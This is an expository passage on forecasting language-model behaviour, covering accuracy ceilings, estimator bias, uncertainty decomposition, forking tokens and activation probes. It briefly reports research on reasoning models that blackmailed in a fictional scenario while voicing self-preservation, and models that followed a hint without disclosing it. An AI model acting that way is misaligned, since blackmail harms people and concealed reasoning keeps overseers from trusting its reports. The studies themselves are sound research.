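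Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of X-rays that may show a need for a cast. A forecast of 50% could mean that every scan is ambiguous, or that half the scans clearly require a cast and the model can't tell which half. One doctor's opinion per scan can't distinguish these cases. If two doctors judge each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones. This method can't be used for outcomes that happen only once, such as a patient's recovery. It is much easier to apply to a language model, because researchers can run the model from the same prompt as many times as their budget allows.

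Pairs of runs can also be used to measure a predictor's ignorance about a single prompt. Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two independent responses to the same input, and let it see the first before predicting the second. A predictor that already gives the true outcome probabilities gains nothing from seeing the first response. After seeing one run end in A, the blind predictor would raise its forecast for A from 50% to 90.5% in the split collection, but keep it at 50% in the coin-flip collection. In the split collection, the original forecast for A times this increase is 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.2025. This equals 0.45², the average squared distance between the blind forecast and the true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Johnson and colleagues prove that this relation holds for any predictor whose forecasts of pairs are calibrated. Training requires pairs, but the trained predictor can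 estimate its own ignorance about a new prompt without a second run.

### Bounds on the ceiling from agreement

The agreement rate also gives limits on the accuracy ceiling. For one prompt, the probability that two independent runs agree is s = Σ q(y)². Replacing one of the two factors q(y) in each term with the largest probability, q_max, can't lower the sum, so

s ≤ q_max Σ q(y) = q_max

The sum also contains q_max² as one of its terms, and no term is negative, so s ≥ q_max². Together these give

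s ≤ q_max ≤ √s

For a test with many prompts, averaging the left-hand inequality over the prompts shows that the ceiling is at least the average agreement rate. The upper limit follows because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The square of the ceiling is therefore at most the average of q_max², which is at most the average of s. So the ceiling lies between the average agreement rate and its square root. An average agreement rate of 90.5% puts the ceiling between 90.5% and 95.1%.

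The ceiling can equal the lower limit. If 81% of prompts have a certain outcome and the other 19% are coin flips, two runs agree with probability 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.905, and the ceiling is also 90.5%. Two runs per prompt can't distinguish this collection from the split one, whose ceiling is 95%, and three runs can't either if A and B are equally common in both. Four runs can, because they divide two against two for 7.1% of the prompts in this collection and only 1.4% in the split one.

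The upper limit is tighter when there are only two possible outcomes. The agreement rate is then s = q_max² + (1 − q_max)², so q_max = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2. Because s is a convex function of q_max, putting the average agreement rate into this formula gives an upper limit on accuracy for the whole test.

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest, two outcomes | Highest, any number of outcomes |
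|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 58% | 58% | 70% | 76% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The bounds are most useful for nearly consistent agents. At 99% agreement, they leave half a percentage point of uncertainty, not counting sampling error.

For the Brier score, the loss floor is the probability that two independent runs of the same prompt differ. The share of pairs that differ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the floor, even with only two runs per prompt. With one pair for each of 1,000 prompts from the split collection, the standard error is about 0.009.

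### Why simple estimates make agents look too predictable

The most obvious way to estimate the ceiling is to take the share of runs with the most common outcome. This estimate is too high on average because it treats whichever outcome happens to lead in the sample as the favorite. Adding prompts doesn't correct this. With ten runs for each of a million coin-flip prompts, the average estimate would be 62%, so a perfect predictor, which would score 50%, would seem to be 12 percentage points below the ceiling.

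Entropy estimates have a similar bias. The entropy of the observed frequencies is too low on average because entropy is a concave function, so random scatter in the frequencies lowers it more than it raises it. If a fair coin is flipped twice, the two flips match half the time, giving an estimate of zero bits, and differ half the time, giving an estimate of one bit. The average estimate is half a bit, while the true entropy is one bit. The table shows the average estimates for a fair coin.

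| Runs per prompt | Share of most common outcome | Entropy of observed frequencies (bits) | Brier floor from observed frequencies | Share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.400 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 62% | 0.92 | 0.450 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 54% | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| True value | 50% | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Putting the observed frequencies into the Brier formula underestimates the floor by a factor of (n − 1)/n for n runs, because it in effect compares each run with itself as well as the others. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects this exactly and gives the share of all pairs of runs that differ.

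No such exact correction exists for the entropy or the ceiling. The chance of any particular set of results in n runs is a polynomial of degree n in the outcome probabilities, so the expected value of any estimate based on those runs is a polynomial of degree at most n. The Brier floor is a polynomial of degree two, which is why two runs are enough. The entropy contains logarithms and the ceiling contains a maximum, so neither is a polynomial, and no estimate from a fixed number of runs can be unbiased for every agent. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues have a related result for groups of cases that a predictor doesn't distinguish. In their result, k labels per case give good estimates of the first k moments of the true probabilities within the group, and two are enough for the Brier version of uncertainty.

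A common approximate correction for entropy adds (M − 1)/(2n) nats, where M is the number of different outcomes in the sample and n is the number of runs. For the coin and ten runs, this raises the average estimate from 0.92 bits to almost exactly one bit. The correction fails if there are many more possible outcomes than runs. With ten runs, the uncorrected estimate is at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, even if the agent chooses evenly among 1,000 answers and the true entropy is about 10 bits.

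Researchers can estimate the ceiling by finding the most common outcome in some of the runs and testing it as a prediction for another run. This estimate tends to be low, because no predictor can have an expected accuracy above the ceiling. For the 70/30 agent with ten runs, using nine runs to predict the tenth gives an average estimate of 66%. The share of the most common outcome across all ten runs averages 71%, so the true ceiling of 70% lies between the two averages.

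All these methods need independent runs with the settings the forecast covers. The data in the study by Subhnil and colleagues don't fully meet this requirement, because each set of 8 or 16 continuations included one greedy run. If sampled continuations succeed with probability 10% and the greedy one also succeeds, the expected success rate is 21% with eight continuations and 16% with sixteen. If the greedy one fails, the rates are 8.8% and 9.4%. The average measured rate therefore depends on the number of runs.

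Subhnil and colleagues also used these rates to label the point in a failed attempt after which the model could no longer recover. Two sets of measurements overlapped, and 84 of the 815 shared attempts labeled as failing partway through in one set were labeled as a different type of failure in the other. They conclude that the highest score any predictor could reach against these labels is unknown. When researchers derive the outcome from a handful of runs, the noise in those runs lowers the ceiling further than the agent's randomness alone would.

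### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually call uncertainty due to chance "aleatoric" and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge "epistemic". The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average of the possible true distributions minus the average of their entropies. For a blind predictor of the split collection, this is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits, and the remaining 0.286 bits are aleatoric. These equal the unread information and the sampler randomness, respectively, in the three-part formula.

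Many researchers object that the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what one treats as known. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the roll of a fair die, the standard example of pure chance, is also a physical process. The sampler is a clearer case because anyone with the seed and an exact copy of the system can replay the run. Its randomness is therefore aleatoric only for a predictor that lacks the seed.

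The definitions also conflict with each other. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a learner that has narrowed the probability of an event down to either 0 or 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if defined by how many possibilities remain.

They describe a similar dispute about aleatoric uncertainty when a model is too simple for its data. For the linear probe with two features, one school counts as aleatoric whatever the best linear probe can't predict, which is the full bit. Another counts only the uncertainty that no predictor could remove, which is 0.286 bits. A researcher who followed the first school might stop looking for better probes.

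A third objection is to the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition is inconsistent with the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. In Young's example, a hidden bit determines the label of every input of type 1, but the training data contain only inputs of type 0, whose labels are coin flips. The usual measure counts all the uncertainty about type 1 as epistemic. More of the same training data would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single observation of type 1 would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that requires data from a different source.

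The split and coin-flip collections have the same structure. A researcher can never tell which one they have by running new prompts once each, but can tell by running a few old prompts a second time.

Young also criticizes the standard way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, which is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Young proves that under some conditions the disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same, and that under others the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting weights. In the split collection, five probes that extract no information from the prompts will all forecast 50%, so their disagreement is zero even though each is missing 0.714 bits.

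*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover all the quantities researchers want to discuss. It proposes starting from a decision and its loss function, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. The loss floors for the log score and for accuracy are examples. Kirchhof and colleagues list another view, in which the terms only distinguish uncertainty that someone intends to reduce from uncertainty they don't. Forecasts of language models suit this use better than most applications do, because the software separates the network from the random numbers. "Aleatoric" has a definite meaning here once a researcher has stated the outcome, the sampling settings and what the predictor may know.

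### A model's ignorance and an observer's ignorance

In research on language models, epistemic uncertainty often means the model's ignorance of a fact, which is different from an observer's ignorance of the model. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B for the actor Walter Matthau's first movie. It consistently answered "The Gangster", but the correct answer is "The Kentuckian". An observer who had seen a few runs could confidently forecast this wrong answer. When asked who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons, the same model correctly answered John Astin with greedy decoding, but sometimes said "Ted Cassidy" when it sampled. Even an observer with perfect knowledge of the model can't predict which runs will contain the mistake.

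In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find a model's own ignorance in its activations. A small model may be uncertain about the next token because it lacks a fact, as after "Vänern is the largest lake in", or because many continuations are reasonable, as after "Vänern is". The true probabilities for ordinary text are unknown, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model was nearly certain, and approximately aleatoric if the large model was also uncertain.

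They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the small model's activations alone. With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 65B as the large one, the probes reached an AUC above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on Wikipedia still had an AUC above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code. The two models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, which would make the task too easy, so they also trained separate probes on tokens for which the small model was about equally uncertain.

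A second method needs no training. It shows the small model a prompt with one of the model's own candidate answers, then repeats the prompt. A model that lacks the fact should tend to copy the answer, as if it had just learned it. This method also performed better than chance.

The main weakness is that the large model used as a stand-in has knowledge gaps of its own. Where both models lack a fact, the uncertainty is wrongly labeled aleatoric. The labels also cover single tokens, not the meaning of whole answers. Still, the results suggest that models' activations contain some information about gaps in their knowledge. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't change the ceiling for forecasting the small model, though. If that model gives "Sweden" a probability of 60%, the best forecast of a sampled token is right 60% of the time, whether the other 40% reflects ignorance or other acceptable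 wordings.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process as sources of stochasticity, and notes that the first two influence the others. A forecaster with a fixed prompt and fixed weights doesn't need separate terms for ambiguity or missing knowledge, since both act through the token probabilities. The distinction matters to someone who wants to improve the answers, because the sensible response to an ambiguous question is to ask for clarification, while missing knowledge calls for a search or a better model. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which is ambiguous because it doesn't name a sport. The paper argues that sampled answers are a poor measure of ambiguity because they also reflect the model's knowledge and how it generates text, so it estimates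 ambiguity from the possible interpretations of the question.

Taparia and colleagues tried to separate three sources of uncertainty by varying one thing at a time. They measured the spread of meanings across answers to five paraphrases of a question, across five versions of the model fine-tuned with different random seeds, and across five sampled runs. They tested how well each measure identified wrong answers. On trivia questions, the best measure was the spread across sampled runs for Llama 3 8B (AUC 0.73) and the spread across paraphrases for Gemma 3 27B (AUC 0.76). The spread across fine-tuned versions, which they intended as a measure of missing knowledge, had an AUC of 0.50 for both models, no better than chance.

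One explanation, suggested by Young's criticism of ensembles, is that versions of a model that differ only in their training seed can share the same gap in knowledge and agree on the same wrong answer. Each sample also had only five answers, which limits the measured entropy to 2.3 bits however varied the model's answers are. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the three measures don't add up to a total, because an ambiguous question also increases the spread across sampled runs.

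## When during generation is the outcome settled?

Most of the ceilings discussed so far apply to forecasts made at the end of the prompt. A forecaster who waits until the model has written part of its output can see some of the sampled tokens, and one who waits until the end can read the answer. The ceiling therefore reaches 100% by the end of every run. It may rise a little with each token or jump at a single one.

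### The outcome distribution as a fair game

Let q(y) be the probability of outcome y given the text so far. The next token will be w with probability p(w), after which the outcome will have a new probability, q_w(y). Every continuation that ends in y begins with exactly one of these tokens, so

q(y) = Σ p(w) q_w(y)

The current probability is the average of the possible next ones. A random sequence with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares a martingale to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the current holdings. (As Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, sampled text also contains a different martingale, the running total of the differences between the tokens drawn and their predicted probabilities.)

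A sampled run's chance of reaching the right answer does not rise on average as the model writes. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem when it starts, its chance halfway through, averaged across runs, is still 60%, although the chance in each run will have gone up or down. The reasoning still matters, but the initial 60% already includes its expected effect.

Each new token gives the forecaster more information, so the ceiling averaged over runs can rise but not fall, though it can fall in a single run. For the agent that first writes a reason about cost or speed, the ceiling rises from 70% to 90% after a reason about cost but drops to 60% after one about speed.

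The average gain from seeing the next token, measured in bits, is the mutual information between that token and the outcome, given the text so far. Over a whole run, these gains add up to the outcome's entropy at the start, because the finished text determines the outcome. This total is fixed, so if one token reveals most of the information, little remains for the others to reveal.

Suppose an agent's first token sends it down the left branch with probability 0.6 and the right branch with probability 0.4. The left branch ends in A with probability 0.95, and the right branch ends in B with probability 0.95. At the end of the prompt, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, so the accuracy ceiling is 59%. After the first token, the ceiling is 95% on either branch. The outcome's entropy falls from 0.976 bits to 0.286, so the token provides 0.690 bits of information about the outcome.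 The other 0.281 of the token's 0.971 bits of entropy provide no information about the outcome, because each branch occasionally leads to the other's usual result.

A token can also provide information about the outcome without raising the accuracy ceiling. Suppose outcome A has a probability of 70%, and the next token will raise it to 90% with probability 1/3 or lower it to 60% with probability 2/3. The token provides 0.078 bits of information on average, which improves only a distributional forecast. A remains the best point forecast either way, so the average ceiling stays at 70%.

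### A limit on large changes

The martingale property also limits how much the outcome distribution can fluctuate along a sampled run. Let q be the probability of A at the start. By the end it has become 1 or 0, and the average squared distance between start and end is q(1 − q). Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so the averages of their squares add up to the same total:

Σ average of (change in A's probability)² = q(1 − q)

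This total is never more than 0.25. A change of 30 percentage points contributes 0.09, so runs of any length can have at most 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 2.8 such changes on average. In the example with two branches, the total is 0.242, and the first token accounts for 0.194 of it.

If the outcome instead settled evenly over 200 tokens, starting from 50/50, the typical change per token would be about 3.5 percentage points. Detecting such small changes takes many samples at every token.

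### Uncertain tokens that decide nothing

The information that a token reveals about the outcome can't exceed the token's entropy. A nearly certain token therefore reveals almost nothing, but an uncertain token may also reveal nothing. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue with "so" or "therefore", and the outcome distribution is 70/30 after either word. The token has one bit of entropy, but knowing it doesn't help a forecaster predict the outcome.

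Some researchers nevertheless use token entropy to identify forks. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses the term "forking tokens" for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats, about a fifth of the tokens in its sample. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with tokens used to plan the next steps of a solution. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others affected only the phrasing. This comparison is indirect because a planning token does not necessarily change the outcome. A direct test requires sampling continuations after each alternative token and comparing their outcomes.

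### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues introduced such a test in December 2024 and hypothesized that single tokens can sharply change what a model goes on to write. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts with a base path, which is one greedy answer to a question. At every token of this path, it considers up to ten alternatives, each with a probability of at least 5%. It samples 30 continuations from each alternative, and a second language model extracts their final answers. Weighting the answers by the alternatives' probabilities gives an estimate of the outcome distribution at that token. A statistical model then searches the resulting series for change points, where the distribution shifts abruptly.

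They applied the method to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Each question took about a million tokens.

| Task | Share of questions with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| Ending a short story | 7% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
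| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

In one physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model stated the acceleration. At that point, the next token was "9" with probability 54% and "8" with probability 29%. Greedy decoding picked "9" and produced the answer 9.8 m/s², although the equation the model had just written gave the correct answer, 8.9. A forecaster would therefore have gained little by waiting until just before the answer.

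Other forks came earlier. In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model named Mia Sara in its first step, after which the wrong answer became nearly certain. In a math problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a run avoids every token that would lead to an outcome distribution very different from the greedy token's. This survival rate averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. They concluded that GPT-3.5's uncertainty was considerably more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest. But a low survival rate doesn't require chaos, since one 60/40 fork is enough to reduce it to 60%. The 20% average for the coin task is also hard to explain, because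 the outcome there was mostly fixed from the start, and a token with a probability of at least 5% can't overturn a nearly certain outcome.

The greedy base path is a more general limitation. The martingale property does not hold along it, because each token is the most likely one rather than a random draw. In the two-branch example, the greedy path always goes left, so the probability of A always rises from 59% to 95%, whereas it falls to 5% in 40% of sampled runs. The distribution estimated at each point is still valid for a model that samples from there on, but the changes along greedy paths may differ in number and direction from those in sampled runs.

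The same month, the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) described a search for "pivotal tokens", which sharply change the chance of solving a problem. The search splits an answer into segments and keeps subdividing any segment over which the chance of success changes by more than a threshold. This needs far fewer samples, but it can miss a fall and a recovery that cancel out within a segment.

### How much of the fluctuation was noise?

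With 30 continuations, an outcome share near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so neighboring estimates can easily differ by 13 points even if the outcome distribution hasn't changed. That is several times the 3.5 points per token we would expect if the outcome settled evenly over 200 tokens.

In *Forking Fast* (August 2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues repeated the analysis with much larger samples. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek model trained to reason. They resampled at every token for Llama and at every sentence for the DeepSeek model, which writes longer answers. They drew 200 continuations from each likely alternative, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The main dataset contained 1.77 billion tokens.

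They then split the continuations into groups and measured how much the groups' estimates disagreed. If disagreement comes only from sampling, it should shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The slope was −0.49 for the two questions with the largest samples and between −0.46 and −0.48 for the full dataset.

This result is weaker evidence for smooth dynamics than it may seem. The error from independent samples follows the square-root law even if the true curve is jagged, because the law describes the error at each point, not the differences between points. The shape of the curves is better evidence. With 1,000 continuations, the outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with a few sharp changes between them.

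The study's smoothing method provides further evidence that the outcome distribution is fairly stable between sharp changes. The method locates those changes and averages neighboring estimates within each stretch between them, which would introduce large errors if the true distribution jumped around from token to token. When Bigelow, Zur and colleagues resampled Llama at every fourth token, smoothing made 30 samples about as accurate as 99 unsmoothed ones. With 100 samples, smoothing no longer helped.

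These results suggest that uncertainty during generation is less chaotic than it first appeared. Much of the token-to-token fluctuation in small samples is noise, and most tokens barely affect the outcome. The forks still appear in the larger samples, though, so a single token can sometimes settle an answer.

The study tested other models, so it can't show how much of the original GPT-3.5 data was noise. It covers only multiple-choice questions, greedy base paths and fairly short continuations, of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the DeepSeek model. The smoothing works least well at the largest forks, where precision matters most. In the 21 questions with these forks, it was slightly less accurate there than the raw data. The method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it. An autonomous AI agent called Silico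 carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

### Testing individual drops

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary sampled runs, to which the martingale property does apply. They took one run from each of seven models on each of 230 math problems and sampled 64 continuations at every token. A cliff token is one after which the estimated chance of a correct answer drops by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error. In practice, the drop had to be at least 18 points. They found 709 cliffs in the 1,610 runs.

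The martingale property provides a check on these cliffs. Suppose the chance of success is q before a token that had probability p, and q_w after it. The other possible tokens have a combined probability of 1 − p, and they lead to success at most every time, so q ≤ p q_w + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

q − q_w ≤ (1 − p)(1 − q) / p

A token with a probability of 99% can therefore lower the chance of success by at most about one percentage point. Yet between 9% and 48% of the cliffs, depending on the model, fell on tokens with a probability above 99%. If the continuations used the same settings as the original runs, the apparent drops of 18 points or more at these tokens must be almost entirely noise.

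That many false positives would not be surprising. When the true chance stays at 50%, a token passes the test by luck roughly 0.3% of the time, and a run can contain hundreds of tokens.

Many of the other cliffs are real. Ko and colleagues took failed runs and sampled fresh continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% of those from after it. Runs can also recover from a cliff. Of the 358 runs with at least one, 32% still reached the correct answer. In one run, the estimated chance of success fell to 16%, then recovered to 80% when the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

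Locating these tokens took 4,047 GPU-hours on A100s, which is one reason to try to predict outcome distributions from activations instead.

### Resampling whole sentences

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer, so several studies resample at each sentence rather than each token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose ten math problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect run for each. At every sentence in these runs, they sampled 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. They then compared the final answers after the original sentence with those after a replacement that had a different meaning.

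Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. The rankings differ because the methods measure different things. If the model is certain to do a calculation correctly, the distribution of final answers already reflects the result before the model does the calculation, but a model forced to answer at that point might get it wrong.

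A sentence's importance, as Bogdan and colleagues define it, also differs from its value to a forecaster. They measure how much the answers would change if the model had written something else, regardless of how likely it was to do so. If a model writes the same plan in 99% of runs, replacing it could change the answer completely, but a forecaster would learn almost nothing from seeing the plan.

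Removing a sentence often has little effect because the model expresses the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the run. They studied runs in which four reasoning models used blackmail in a fictional scenario. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove, and doing so barely changed the outcome. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

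In another of their experiments, the outcome settled gradually. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, and selected 40 runs in which it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentences of each run into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden rise at any one sentence. In these cases, the hint influenced the answer through many small choices rather than a single decisive one.

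In both studies, the researchers selected most of their runs by outcome, and runs selected this way do not follow the martingale. In the example with two branches, the probability of A after the first token averages 59% over all runs but 92% over runs that end in A, because most of those went left. An upward trend in runs chosen for ending in A is therefore partly a result of the selection, and doesn't mean that a forecaster watching a new run should expect A to become more likely.

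Macar and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment. They sampled 500 runs for each of eight prompts asking Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, and continued each run once from every sentence. They compared the answers before and after similar sentences and found, for example, that calling the candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. A single continuation gives little information about one run, but averaging over many runs gives a reliable estimate of a typical effect.

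### Recognizing a settled outcome

A forecaster could wait until some outcome reaches a probability of 80% and then predict it. If the probabilities are exact, at least 80% of these forecasts will be right. An outcome's starting probability limits how often it can reach 80%. An outcome that starts at 30% can do so in at most 37.5% of runs, because at least 80% of those runs end in that outcome and only 30% of all runs do.

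*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb et al., 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a run commits at the first point after which one answer's probability stays at or above 80% until the end. This is useful for describing finished runs, but a forecaster can't apply it during a run because the probability may still fall below 80%.

Researchers tracked when the outcome was settled in sampled runs from 16 open models on three math benchmarks and one science benchmark. Raising the temperature delayed this point on average, and training models to follow instructions made it earlier. But the timing varied more between runs of the same model on the same benchmark than between models or between benchmarks. The model and the type of task are therefore poor guides to how long a forecaster should wait.

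These measurements probably place commitment too late in many runs, because they rely on only 16 sampled continuations per checkpoint. An answer with a true probability of 90% appears in fewer than 80% of 16 samples about 7% of the time. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one such dip is about 50%, and each dip resets the commitment time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that restarting a greedy run partway through and continuing greedily is a misleading test of early commitment. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the model always reproduces the same ending, which makes the answer seem settled from the first token. They instead compared the probabilities that a small Qwen model gave to "yes" and "no" verdicts at each point in its answer. On simple arithmetic questions, the preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before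 the verdict appeared. The comparison measures what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point, so the preference can settle later than the outcome distribution does.

An outcome can also settle on a wrong answer, which is still easy to forecast, as in the Walter Matthau example. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) found that in models that had only been pretrained, steps that reduced uncertainty about the answer did not reliably make the correct answer more likely. The link was generally stronger in models trained to follow instructions or to reason.

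## How close do predictors that read activations come to the ceiling?

Measuring how close a predictor comes to the ceiling requires an estimate of the ceiling for the same prompts, sampling settings and point at which the activations are read. Most studies of activations lack this estimate because they run each prompt only once. A few run each prompt many times and have the predictor estimate the resulting probabilities, which is much closer to a direct comparison with the ceiling.

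### Predicting answer probabilities

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, answer ten multiple-choice algebra questions. At every token of each answer, they estimated the outcome distribution with Forking Paths Analysis, the resampling method from the previous section. They trained a linear probe to predict this distribution from Llama's activations at the same token. For comparison, they trained another probe on the activations of Gemma-2 2B as it read the same text.

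Their score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or excess log loss, so a perfect forecast scores zero.

| Forecast | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's own activations | 0.11 |
| Probe on Gemma's activations | 0.19 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

If these values are in nats, 0.11 is the excess loss from forecasting either 47% or 88% for option A of the 70/30 agent. Some of the 0.11 may be noise in the target, since even a perfect forecast differs from the frequencies in a finite sample. With five plausible answers and 30 continuations, a perfect forecast has an average divergence of about 0.07. The 0.85 baseline is only a rough comparison. It puts all probability on one answer, which gives an infinite divergence whenever another answer is possible, so the calculation must have smoothed the zeros or reversed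 the direction of the divergence.

The main weakness is that Zur and colleagues tested the probe on held-out token positions, not on new questions. The outcome distribution often barely changes over long stretches of an answer, so a held-out token usually has almost the same distribution as its neighbors in the training data. A probe could score well just by identifying which part of a training answer a token comes from.

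The Gemma probe helps control for this, because Gemma's activations also reflect the text and the position in it. Its score of 0.19 suggests that the text explains most of the success. Llama's advantage of 0.08 is evidence that its activations contain further information about its own future answers, but the comparison covers only ten questions and two models of different sizes. The study also selected questions on which Llama was uncertain, with its most common answer appearing in four to six of ten sampled runs. The study therefore shows that a probe can come fairly close to the outcome distribution within an answer it has partly seen, but not how close it would come on a new question.

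Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested new prompts in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They sampled ten responses per prompt at T = 1 from four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. After every sentence of every response, they sampled ten continuations and recorded how often the model went on to show a certain behavior, such as complying with a harmful request. Depending on the model and behavior, 23% to 88% of prompts led to some responses with the behavior and some without it.

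A linear probe then predicted these frequencies from the activations of one middle layer at the end of each sentence. Its average error was about 20 to 30 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and typically 10 to 20 points on free-form tasks, in all cases better than always predicting the dataset's average. The probe also identified the more likely behavior 64% to 91% of the time.

This last figure is the share of sentences for which the forecast and the measured frequency were on the same side of 50%, not the accuracy of forecasting single runs. With exact frequencies, a perfect probe would score 100%, even if every behavior had a probability close to 50%. But ten continuations give only rough frequencies. If a behavior has a true probability of 60%, it appears in at most five of ten continuations 37% of the time, and a perfect probe then counts as wrong.

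The same noise affects the average error. When the true probability is 50%, a perfect forecast differs from the frequency in ten continuations by an average of 12 percentage points. The free-form results may therefore be close to the best possible where the outcome is still open, but this noise disappears once the outcome is settled. The test also includes sentences from the final answer, which probably improve the averages because the behavior may already be visible in the text.

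Small samples can also make minor differences in wording look important. In one example, continuations complied with a request 70% of the time when the response opened with "Okay, so I need to", compared with 40% when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". With ten continuations each, the difference is 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

### Predicting whether an answer would recur

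In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a forecaster to read one finished run and predict how often the model would give the same answer again. For the 70/30 agent, the right forecast is 0.7 after a run that ends in A and 0.3 after a run that ends in B. Levy et al. ran OLMo-3-7B-Think ten times, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, on each of 4,500 questions covering fact checking, logic and math word problems.

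The forecaster is a copy of OLMo with a small prediction network on top, and training adjusted both. On 225 held-out questions, its forecasts had a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, of 0.571 with the measured rates (95% interval 0.476 to 0.657). The Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, was 0.667. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without special training, had Spearman correlations of 0.305 and 0.308. The probability that OLMo gave to the tokens of its final answer correlated only weakly with the measured rates, at 0.129. With Qwen3.5-2B as the target model, the forecaster's correlation was 0.740.

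The averages combine scores that differ widely by question type. On fact checking, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than the trained forecaster (0.607 against 0.580). On math word problems, the forecaster scored only 0.140.

Sampling error in the measured rates limits how high the correlations can go. Suppose half the runs have answers that recur with probability 0.9, and the other half have answers that recur with probability 0.6. These true probabilities have a variance of 0.0225. Measuring them with nine other runs adds noise with an average variance of 0.0183. The Pearson correlation of a perfect forecaster would then be

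√(0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0183)) ≈ 0.74

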